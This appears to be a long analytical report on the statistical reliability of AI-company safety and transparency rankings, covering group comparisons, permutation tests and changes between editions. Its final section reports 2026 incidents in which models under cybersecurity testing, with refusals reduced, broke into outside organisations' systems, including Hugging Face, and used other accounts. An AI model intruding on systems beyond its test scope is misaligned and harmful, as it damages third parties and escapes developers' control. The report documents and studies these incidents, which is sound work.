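Comparisons of AI developers already include most of the leading companies. In the 2025 transparency index, the five open developers averaged 50 points out of 100 and the eight closed ones averaged 35 (author's arithmetic). The 15-point difference needs no margin for sampling error if it is used only to describe those 13 companies. The scorers may have made mistakes, but scoring more companies would not correct them.

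People who say that open developers are more transparent usually mean more than that the open developers among these 13 companies scored higher. They may want the claim to cover Microsoft, which declined to take part, or companies founded later. They may also mean that releasing a model's weights makes a company more transparent. Thirteen companies are a small sample for either of these broader claims. Each company's score depends on much besides openness, such as how much its managers care about documentation, and in a group of five these other influences may not average out.

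Nobody drew these companies at random, so the usual formulas for sampling error don't strictly apply. The formulas still give a rough idea of how large a gap could arise from ordinary variation between companies.

### One company cannot represent Europe

FLI notes under the heading "European dissonance" that the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety, while Mistral, the top European AI company, came last in the index. Mistral is the only European company included, so its score can't show whether European developers generally do worse than others.

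The five US companies' scores range from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic, so judging a country by a single company could be misleading. If FLI had included only xAI, the US would have appeared slightly worse than China, whose three companies average 0.74 (author's arithmetic). European developers may vary just as much.

Even if a company's region had nothing to do with its score, Mistral, the only European company among the nine, would have a one-in-nine chance of coming last. Last place is the worst possible result, so no score Mistral could have received would have been strong evidence about Europe.

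Which companies count as European is also debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to a US company. If FLI had counted it as European, Europe would have had one company in third place and one in last.

FLI also finds that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one company each from the US, China and Europe received a failing grade. This shows that failing grades are not confined to one region, but it doesn't show that the regions are equally bad, since the failures were one of five US companies, one of three Chinese companies and the only European one.

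Wan and colleagues were more cautious, comparing only US companies with all others so that each group had at least four members. Their index covers nine US companies, two Chinese, one French and one Israeli. The US companies averaged 43 and the others 35.5, but the US lead shrinks to one point without IBM (author's arithmetic). Wan and colleagues say their data cannot support finer regional conclusions. They also acknowledge that their English-language searches and their US-based team's idea of accountability may have disadvantaged companies from other countries.

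### Open and closed models

The five open developers scored 95 (IBM), 66 (AI21 Labs), 32 (DeepSeek), 31 (Meta) and 26 (Alibaba). The eight closed developers scored 72 (Writer), 46 (Anthropic), 41 (Google), 39 (Amazon), 35 (OpenAI), 18 (Mistral), 14 (Midjourney) and 14 (xAI). The open developers scored 15 points higher on average, but the scores within each group differ by much more than that.

The standard error of the gap estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance. To calculate it, we square each group's standard deviation (29.8 for open developers and 19.7 for closed), divide each square by the number of companies in the group, add the two results and take the square root. This gives about 15 points, as large as the gap. With groups this small, a 95% margin is about 36 points either way, so open developers in general could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points behind closed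 developers to 50 points ahead (author's arithmetic).

A permutation test reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the companies are a random sample. It measures how often a gap this large would appear if the labels "open" and "closed" had nothing to do with the scores:

1. Keep the 13 scores as they are and remove the labels.
2. Choose any five companies, call them "open", and calculate the gap between their average and that of the other eight.
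3. Repeat this for every possible choice of five. There are 1,287.
4. Count the choices that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

The "open" group leads by at least 15 points in 199 of the 1,287 cases, or 15%. Including the cases where it trails by that much brings the total to 384, or 30% (author's arithmetic). Researchers often want this figure to be below 5% before they treat a pattern as more than chance. A gap this size would therefore be unremarkable if openness made no difference, though the 30% is not the probability that openness makes no difference.

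A leave-one-out check recalculates the gap with each company removed in turn, to show how far the result depends on any single company. The gap rises to 21 points without Alibaba and falls to 4 without IBM (author's arithmetic). A general claim about open developers should not depend so heavily on one of them, even though IBM's score is not an error and IBM is both open and transparent.

The gap also depends on how the researchers classify Mistral. Mistral describes itself as an open-weight developer, but Wan and colleagues count it as closed because it did not openly release the weights of its flagship, Mistral Medium 3. Moving Mistral to the open group would halve the gap to about 7 points (author's arithmetic).

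Wan and colleagues qualify the headline result by dividing the open developers into two groups: IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. They conclude that openness goes along with transparency but does not guarantee it. The average of 50 for all five describes neither group well, and no open developer scored between 33 and 65.

Openness is more clearly connected with some of the indicators. Four of them cover basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The open developers satisfied 80% of these on average and the closed ones 12.5%. Only five of the 1,287 possible ways to choose the "open" group would give it an average that high (author's arithmetic). The pattern also makes sense, because anyone who downloads a model can inspect its structure, so its developer gains little by keeping that secret. The evidence that open developers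 disclose more about the model itself is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more transparent overall.

### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

A small number of companies can still provide strong evidence of an association. The Frontier Model Forum had six members at the end of 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These were the six highest scorers among the 16 companies in the White House study. Each satisfied at least 20 of the 30 indicators, while IBM, the highest scorer among the other ten, satisfied 16.

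There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so if membership had nothing to do with scores, the six members would have a 1 in 8,008 chance of taking the top six places. Members satisfied 10.1 more indicators than non-members on average, and the difference stays between 9.2 and 10.6 when any single company is left out (author's arithmetic).

As with the companies that answered FLI's survey, the figure overstates the evidence somewhat if someone noticed the pattern only after seeing the scores. But even if Wang and colleagues had tried 100 groupings, the chance of finding at least one result this unusual by luck would be little more than 1%.

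### Why membership may not be the cause

The scoring explains a small part of the association. Members largely earned two of the four information-sharing indicators by belonging to the forum, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as a place where companies exchange information about risks. If all four indicators are removed, members satisfy between 17 and 21 of the remaining 26, and no other company satisfies more than 14. The gap between the group averages falls only from 34 to 32 percentage points (author's arithmetic).

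Confounding is harder to rule out. It occurs when another characteristic is linked to both group membership and the score, so the groups would differ even if membership had no effect. For example, companies that build the most advanced models have more reason to join the forum and may also have more reason to test for the risks in the White House commitments. The first version of the commitments used five models as its reference point: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. All five came from companies that founded the forum or later joined it.

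All six forum members also signed the commitments early, in July 2023, and Inflection was the only other company that did. Inflection scored 37%, below the 45% average of the companies that signed in September, which hints that signing early was not enough to produce a high score. But Inflection is only one company, and no forum member signed late, so the study can't separate membership from early signing as explanations.

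Company size is a third possibility, since large companies can afford more staff to write policies and reports. It can't be the whole explanation, because Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, scored 80%.

The forum may also have helped its members. Wang and colleagues note that it has published technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. The four founding members also scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. This could be because members benefit more the longer they belong, or because the companies that cared most about safety founded the forum.

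In the transparency index, five of the six members averaged 38 points and the other companies averaged 42 (author's arithmetic). Wan and colleagues found that members disclosed considerably less about how they build their models, including the data and computing power they use, and slightly more about topics such as usage policies. Whatever sets members apart in the White House study does not make them more transparent in general.

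### Too few companies to adjust for everything

If there were thousands of companies, a researcher could deal with confounding by comparing open and closed developers of the same size, in the same country and with the same kind of customers. The table makes this kind of comparison for the transparency index using only two of these characteristics. Wan and colleagues classify a company as enterprise-focused if it offers other businesses direct access to its flagship model but has no consumer app in Google's app store, so Amazon counts as one.

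| Type of company | Open developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| US, enterprise-focused | IBM 95 | Writer 72, Amazon 39 |
| US, other | Meta 31 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |
| Outside the US, enterprise-focused | AI21 Labs 66 | None |
| Outside the US, other | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | Mistral 18 |

The open developers lead by 39.5 points in the first row, 1 in the second and 11 in the fourth, but each of these comparisons has only one company on one side. AI21 Labs has no closed counterpart. Also dividing developers by size, into established technology firms and startups, would create 16 combinations of characteristics, of which six would be empty and eight would contain one company (author's arithmetic). IBM's only match would then be Amazon, so any difference between the two companies would look like an effect of openness.

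We can still run a regression, which estimates the effect of several characteristics at once, but we can't use it to determine whether openness matters once we allow for the other characteristics. Regression fills the gaps in the table by assuming that openness adds the same number of points for every kind of company, although the rows suggest that it doesn't. Adjusting for country and business model gives open developers a lead of about 16 points, with a 95% margin of error of 23 points either way. Without IBM, the estimated lead is 7 points (author's arithmetic).

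### The danger of trying many groupings

Wan and colleagues grouped their 13 companies by seven characteristics. If none of the characteristics was related to transparency, and the seven groupings were unrelated to each other, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. There are 4,095 ways to divide 13 companies into two groups, and about 200 of them would pass (author's arithmetic). Someone who looks at the scores first can therefore easily find a characteristic that appears to explain them.

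The seven groupings also overlap. IBM is in the higher-scoring group every time, so its 95 points contribute to every gap in the table below. The author calculated these gaps from the published scores.

| Higher-scoring group | Compared with | Gap in points | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused companies | All others | 39.4 | 30.4 |
| Companies that wrote their own reports | Companies that did not | 29.1 | 22.3 |
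| Open developers | Closed developers | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice | Non-signatories | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| US companies | Companies elsewhere | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum | Members | 3.7 | −3.8 |
| Established firms | Startups | 0.6 | −10.2 |

In the last row, the gap between the two groups depends on how one company is classified. Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 for established firms and 35.6 for startups. Their text lists xAI as an established firm, but the 46.4 average leaves it out. With xAI included, the two groups' averages are almost equal.

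One way to allow for several attempts is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of groupings tried, which gives 0.7% for seven. The result for enterprise-focused companies passes this stricter test, because only three of the 715 ways to choose four companies from 13 (0.4%, author's arithmetic) give an average as high as theirs. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and wants to know more about it.

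A result that passes the permutation test can still be biased. All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own reports, which may have raised their scores. One company that refused to take part said that this type of transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. If secretive enterprise-focused companies tend to refuse, the ones that take part will be more transparent than enterprise-focused companies as a whole. A permutation test can't detect this, because it only rearranges the companies that the researchers scored.

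### Using group patterns to decide what to study next

These patterns are useful even though they don't establish causes. A customer choosing among the 13 companies can see that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclose the most, and doesn't need to know whether having business customers makes a company more transparent. Researchers with limited time can reasonably start with a characteristic shared by the top six of 16 companies.

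Comparing the open and closed models of a single company would be more informative. If the company documents its open models better, the difference can't come from its size, country or business model, because these are the same for both. Google would be a good candidate, since it publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini.

To study the effect of joining the Frontier Model Forum, a researcher could compare what Amazon and Meta published before and after they joined in May 2024 with what non-members published over the same months. If the two companies met most of the indicators before joining, membership could not have been the reason they met them. To compare European developers with others, FLI would first have to score more European developers, even if their models are less capable than Mistral's.

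## Telling lasting differences from changes between editions

Of the six companies graded in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. Someone who read only the first edition of either index could not have told from the scores whether the leading company would stay ahead.

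### Four parts of a score

A company's score in one edition is the sum of four parts:

score = lasting level + edition shift + change that year + measurement error

The lasting level is what the company would score on average over many editions. The edition shift raises or lowers every company's score by the same amount, for example because the publisher made the questions harder. The change that year is anything that moves only one company's score, such as a new safety team or a report the company didn't write. Measurement error covers the scorers' mistakes, including evidence they missed.

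Meta's transparency score of 31 in 2025 was 12 points below the average for the six companies. Meta may usually disclose less than the others, by enough to explain the whole gap. It may usually score 18 points above average and have dropped 30 points that year. Or it may be exactly average, and the scorers missed disclosures worth 12 points. Each explanation would produce a score of 31, so a reader with only the 2025 edition cannot choose between them.

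A second edition helps distinguish a company's lasting level from temporary changes and measurement error, which mostly don't carry over between editions. Meta scored 18 points above the average in 2023, which counts against the first account. To separate a company's real change from measurement error, someone also has to score the same evidence twice.

Comparing more editions does not remove an error that the publisher repeats in each one. If researchers searched only in English each year, a Chinese company would consistently appear less transparent than it is, and any estimate of its lasting level of transparency would include that error.

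### Six companies in three editions

The table gives the scores that Wan et al. and Bommasani et al. report for the six companies. The author calculated the averages and the last column.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average distance from the edition's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +11.1 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | +4.1 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +0.1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −0.2 |
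| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −1.6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −13.6 |
| Mean of the six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | |

The changes the two teams report match these scores, except that Wan and colleagues say in one place that Meta's score has fallen 23 points since 2024. It has fallen 29 points since then, and 23 is the drop since 2023.

The order in 2025 was close to the reverse of the order in 2023. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and only Google kept its place. The rank correlation between the two editions is −0.66. With only six companies, about 9% of random orders would show a reversal at least this strong, so it is weak evidence that high scorers tend to become low scorers. The correlation between neighbouring editions is slightly positive, at 0.26 for both 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025 (all author's arithmetic).

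Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between companies. It can be estimated from the table in four steps (author's arithmetic), using the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

1. Subtract each edition's mean from its scores, which removes the edition shift, and average the results for each company. These six averages, shown in the last column, have a variance of 65.3.
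2. Measure how far each company's results move around its own average. This variance is 169.6, so a typical swing is 13 points.
3. Six companies with the same lasting level would still have different averages, because three editions are too few for the swings to cancel out. The variance of their averages would be 169.6 / 3, or 56.5.
4. The remaining 8.8 is the estimated variance of the lasting differences. Reliability is 8.8 / (8.8 + 169.6), or about 0.05.

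On this estimate, about 5% of the variation among the six companies in a single edition reflects lasting differences. This reliability estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. Reliability cannot be negative, so the lower end means zero. If the true value were near the upper end, a single edition would be a fairly good guide to lasting differences. Six companies and three editions are too few to settle how reliable a single edition is, but these data do not support treating one year's transparency ranking as a description of lasting differences between the companies.

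Disagreement between scorers accounts for very little of the 13-point swing. The two scorers disagreed on between 10 and 15 indicators per company in each edition. Even if a coin toss had settled every disagreement, a company's total would typically have moved by about 2 points (author's arithmetic). Most of the swing must therefore come from evidence the scorers missed, or from changes in what the companies disclosed or how the researchers asked.

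### Why the transparency scores moved

Between 2023 and 2024 the researchers kept all 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point, but they changed the source of the evidence from their own searches to reports written by the companies. Three companies kept the same flagship model, which makes them a good test of the new procedure. AI21 Labs' score rose by 50 points, Meta's by 6 and OpenAI's by 1.

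AI21 Labs was judged on Jurassic-2 both times. About half of its 75 points in 2024 came from information that it first published during the scoring process, including its first model card for Jurassic-2. Across all 14 companies, such new information added an average of 14.2 points. These gains were real, because outsiders could now read information that had not been public before. But the companies published it in answer to the researchers' questions, so the rise doesn't show that they had become more open in general.

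The questions also changed in 2025. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 from old ones, and added 55 new ones. Several of the adapted indicators were stricter, so some of the fall in scores from 2024 to 2025 comes from the stricter standard. High scores were still possible, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 with answers that closely followed the format of the researchers' examples.

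Some companies also disclosed less than before. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the model on which it was judged in 2025. Its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of content the model should refuse to produce, but Meta gave no comparable list for Llama 4. In 2024 Meta said it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it named only the type of chip and not the number. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but declined to name a supplier in 2025. These cases are better evidence than the totals that companies became less open, because each compares one company's answers to much the same question in two years.

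Meta dropped by 29 points from 2024 to 2025, while the average for the six companies dropped by 10.8, so about 18 points of Meta's fall go beyond the general decline (author's arithmetic). Even this remainder may partly reflect the new questions, if they covered subjects on which Meta says little.

About two-thirds of the fall in the headline average, from 58 to 41, came from a change in which companies were scored. Stanford CRFM summarised the fall as companies scoring worse. The nine companies in both editions did score lower on average, but their drop from 55.3 to 49.2 accounts for only about a third of the fall. The five companies that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, and one of them, the partnership behind the StarCoder model, had that year's highest score, 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 (all author's arithmetic).

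### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The scores in the next table come from four editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
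| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Applying the same calculation to the six companies that appear in all four editions gives a reliability of 0.88, with an interval from about 0.65 to 0.98 (author's arithmetic). So a single edition of this index has been a good guide to the next, at least for telling the leading group from the rest.

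It has been a poor guide to the order within the lower group. The table gives rank correlations between successive editions, which the author calculated for companies that appear in both.

| Editions compared | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The other companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and July 2025 | 0.5 | −0.5 (three companies) | 0.77 |
| July 2025 and December 2025 | 1.0 | 0.8 (four companies) | 0.96 |
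| December 2025 and July 2026 | 1.0 | 0.1 (five companies) | 0.79 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped places between the first two editions, and Hardin (2025) made this the headline of the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The top three have kept the same order since then. Below them, the order in July 2026 was almost unrelated to the order in December 2025. The overall correlation is still 0.79, because three companies that never move and stay far ahead of the rest are enough to produce a high figure.

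A correlation based on three companies can take only four values, so the individual entries mean little. Reliability estimates use more data and show the same pattern. Over the four editions, estimated reliability is about 0.85 within the top three and below zero for Meta, xAI and Z.ai (author's arithmetic). These last three companies have swapped places so often that their average scores over the four editions are nearly the same, ranging from 0.93 for Z.ai to 1.03 for Meta.

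Reliability therefore depends on which companies are compared as well as on how well they are scored. If the publisher dropped Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and changed nothing else, its index would be far less reliable.

Part of the stability at the top may also come from the panel, because six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also graded the companies in December 2025. A reviewer who gave Anthropic a B last time may start from a B this time. If the panel overrates Anthropic, it probably does so in every edition, and the error appears in the calculation as a lasting difference. The transparency index doesn't independently support a lasting lead by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because all three average within two points of the mean of the six companies on that index.

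### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their December scores were only 0.07 apart, and only 0.19 separated fourth place from eighth, so a small change in score could move a company several places. Meta would have come fourth in July if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the companies around it all fell below 0.9.

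Meta's score still rose. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a fuller safety framework, more internal and external testing of its models, and rewards for outsiders who find faults related to catastrophic risks. Meta also answered the survey, which it had not done in December, but it was the first time xAI had not.

The two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, make the totals harder to compare. Both are in the current-harms domain, and the other five domains have the same indicators in both editions. A reader can therefore remove the current-harms grade from the published totals and see how each company's score changed on the other five domains. The result is approximate because it relies on letter grades, with an error of up to about 0.1 for most companies and 0.15 for xAI.

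| Company | Change in total score | Change on the five unchanged domains (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.2 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.4 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.5 |

Meta improved more on the unchanged questions than its total suggests. Its grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D-. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with its sexual companion chatbots. They could hardly have given such incidents as much weight in December, when the domain had no indicator for them.

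xAI's fall looks less special in this table than in the ranking. DeepSeek and Z.ai lost nearly as much, and Alibaba Cloud lost ground too. In governance, all four companies had a D or D+ in December, and in July three had an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. It is possible that four companies in two countries all weakened their governance in seven months. But most of the domain concerns whistleblowing, and a company that has never published a whistleblowing policy has none to withdraw. A more likely explanation for much of the drop is that the panel became stricter with companies that offer little evidence. Two reviewers had left it and one had joined.

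The comments on xAI's safety framework also suggest stricter grading. In December the Future of Life Institute noted that the framework did not specify what would happen if a model exceeded one of its limits. It raised the same objection in July, but the grade fell from a D+ to a D.

On the five unchanged domains, xAI was roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in July. It finished behind both because it got an F for current harms, while they each got a C-. Reviewers gave the F because people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI did have a bad half-year, but its drop of three places also reflects a stricter panel and close scores in the middle of the ranking.

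### When a policy changes after the rating

A score can go out of date when a company replaces the document that was scored. Of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 in February 2026. In the earlier version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, with the decision depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

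Anthropic's score of 34% still correctly describes version 2.2, but someone who used it after February to argue that Anthropic has the strongest commitments would be relying on a promise that the company had withdrawn. In other ratings by SaferAI, a company's score could change between 2024 and 2025 even if its framework had not, because only the 2025 ratings rest on published frameworks alone.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened promises to pause, and Axios reports that reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each developer will pause only when the others do, none of them has to pause first. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause by several companies and countries, but the proposals do not specify what would trigger it or who would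 decide.

The grades for safety frameworks barely register the change:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade went up in the edition that covered its retreat. Its framework also had features that reviewers could credit, such as a named officer responsible for the policy, an outside check on whether the company follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers could decide that these outweighed the lost promise. The trend in the grades would have misled someone who cares most about that promise, and they would have needed to read both versions of the policy.

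### Regression to the mean

AI21 Labs and Amazon had the lowest transparency scores of the six companies in 2023 and gained the most in 2024. This doesn't show that bad public scores shamed them into improving, because their scores could have risen through regression to the mean. The lowest scorers in any edition tend to include companies that had an unusually bad year or suffered from a scoring error. Such bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so their next scores tend to be closer to the average even if nobody reacts to the ranking. High scorers tend to drift down for the same reason.

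Its size depends on reliability:

expected next score = mean + reliability × (present score − mean)

IBM scored 95 in 2025, when the mean was 41. If the mean stays the same, we should expect IBM to score about 68 next time with a reliability of 0.5, about 44 with 0.05, and about 89 with 0.88 (author's arithmetic). A fall to 68 would therefore not show that IBM had become complacent. The formula treats IBM as a typical member of the group, so someone with good reason to think it is exceptional should expect a smaller fall.

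Regression to the mean cannot fully explain the changes in the six companies' scores. It would bring high and low scorers closer together, but on its own it would not tend to put the former leaders at the bottom. Meta started 18 points above the average and finished 12 points below it in 2025. That fall requires a further cause, and Meta's thinner disclosures for Llama 4 are an obvious one.

To find out whether a ranking changes companies' behaviour, a researcher needs companies that were not ranked the first time. Bommasani and colleagues describe an example from face recognition research, in which a 2017 audit found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed very unequally for different groups of people. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The first three had reduced their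 disparities considerably, while those of Amazon and Kairos were about as large as the first three's had been a year before. Regression to the mean would not produce such a contrast unless the auditors had picked the first three for their bad results.

A similar comparison in the transparency index gives a different answer. Eight companies had been scored in 2023 and gained 19 points on average in 2024. Six others took part for the first time in 2024 and averaged 57.5, one point less than the eight. A previous public score seems to have added little to the effect of the new reporting procedure, which applied to all the companies. However, the newcomers had volunteered and could read the published questions before answering, so the ranking may have influenced them too.

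### Linking one edition to the next

The simplest way for publishers to make editions easier to compare is to keep a core of unchanged indicators and publish a separate score for it. The institute kept 35 of its indicators for July 2026, which made the comparison of five domains above possible. The same comparison isn't possible within current harms, because reviewers grade whole domains and that domain's grade covers seven old indicators and two new ones. A second grade for the seven old indicators would solve this with little extra work.

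Wan and colleagues have scores for every indicator, but only nine indicators stayed the same between editions. They used these nine to compare what companies wrote in different years, and found the withdrawn disclosures described above. A total based on nine yes-or-no questions would be too coarse to show much more, since changing one answer would move it by 11 percentage points.

A fixed core also becomes less useful with age. An indicator that every company satisfies, such as the one on change logs, no longer distinguishes between them. Companies can learn to satisfy familiar questions without changing much else, and new dangers may require questions that nobody thought of when the core was chosen. The United Nations revised its Human Development Index, which it uses to compare countries, several times in the 1990s and 2000s, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the index is still among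 the most trusted. A publisher that revises its questions needs a way to link the old scores to the new ones.

Scoring old evidence by the new rules is one way to separate changes in the rules from changes in a company's disclosures. Meta's score fell 29 points, from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Suppose researchers scored its 2024 report with the 2025 indicators and gave it 45, a figure invented for this example. Then 15 of the lost points would be due to the stricter rules and 14 to changes in Meta's disclosures. But the 2024 reports don't cover the 55 new indicators, because companies weren't asked about them, so this comparison would be fair only for the 45 indicators that the researchers kept or adapted.

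The Future of Life Institute could do something similar by giving its present reviewers the December evidence on two or three companies and comparing their grades with the original ones. If they now gave xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek an F for governance on the old evidence, stricter marking would explain the fall in July. Reviewers would recognise the companies, and some would remember their earlier grades, so the newest panel member's grades would be the most informative. This would take only a few hours of each expert's time.

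Averaging several editions reduces the influence of any one year. To reach a chosen reliability for the average, a publisher needs

number of editions = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

where r is the reliability of one edition. The table uses a target of 0.8, which researchers often regard as good enough for comparing groups (author's arithmetic, rounded up).

| Reliability of one edition | Editions needed |
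|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.88 | 1 |

Four editions of an index that appears twice a year take about two years to collect. Seventy-six editions of an annual index would take 76 years, so if the estimate of 0.05 is roughly right, averaging will not in practice make the transparency ranking of these six companies reliable. The formula also assumes that errors in different editions are independent, which is doubtful when most of the panel stays the same.

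An average is a poor guide when a company has really changed. Meta averages 48 for transparency over three editions and Anthropic averages 44, although Anthropic was 15 points ahead in 2025. Someone choosing a supplier this year should use the latest scores and check whether the company has released a new model or rewritten its policies since the cut-off date. The average is more useful for predicting how a company will treat a model it has not yet built, provided that its managers and business are still much the same.

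## Checking scores against safety failures

A developer could lead an index for years without its models being any safer in use. If an index measures safety, developers with higher scores should later have fewer failures, and we can check this by comparing the scores with the failures that followed.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These were also the four highest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index. If reporting an incident were unrelated to a company's score, the chance of this overlap would be 1 in 126 (author's calculation). Taken at face value, the companies with the best safety scores had the most failures.

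### How the incidents came to light

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some of their usual refusals reduced. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

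OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

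More cases from Irregular's tests followed. OpenAI disclosed one on 4 August (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta confirmed another the next day, which the news site The Information had reported first (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed three on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Irregular says it had notified the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

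| Company | When it happened | How it came to light | When the company made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it | 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | Anthropic searched its past tests | 30 July |
| OpenAI (Irregular's test) | Not stated | OpenAI disclosed it | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular told Meta, and The Information reported it | 5 August |
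| Google (three incidents) | May | Irregular told the companies, and the Wall Street Journal reported it | 18 September |

Outsiders have examined the Hugging Face incident in more detail than any other. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts (METR, 2026). The investigation is good evidence about one incident, but it can't provide a count of OpenAI's failures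 to compare with other companies' counts.

### Dates and counting rules

Testing whether scores predict failures requires failures that happened after the scores. FLI stopped accepting evidence on 3 June. Google's incidents and at least some of Anthropic's happened before then. The intrusion at Hugging Face came later, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traces the underlying behaviour to more than two months before the incident.

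The order matters because FLI has an indicator for major safety incidents. If reviewers already know about an incident, they can lower the company's grade for it, and the grade will then match the incident record because it was partly based on it. This could not have happened with the incidents from April and May, because the companies themselves found out about them only in July. These incidents can help show whether the July scores accurately describe the first half of 2026, but not whether the scores predict what happens afterward.

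The count also needs a closing date that leaves time for reports to appear. Anthropic disclosed its incidents six days after identifying them. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google detected its incidents in July. It confirmed them in September. A count that closed on 1 September would have included three incidents for Anthropic and none for Google.

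A comparison must also count every developer's failures by the same rule. Anthropic reports three incidents, but they involved six test runs, and software from one run ended up on 15 real systems. The Hugging Face intrusion is one incident or five, depending on whether the accounts on other services count separately. The companies' own descriptions don't provide a common rule. OpenAI concluded that its July incident was a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developer intends) as well as of security, while Google does not regard its incidents as misalignment. A count of "alignment failures" based on these statements would include OpenAI's incident and exclude Google's, even though no one had applied the same definition to both.

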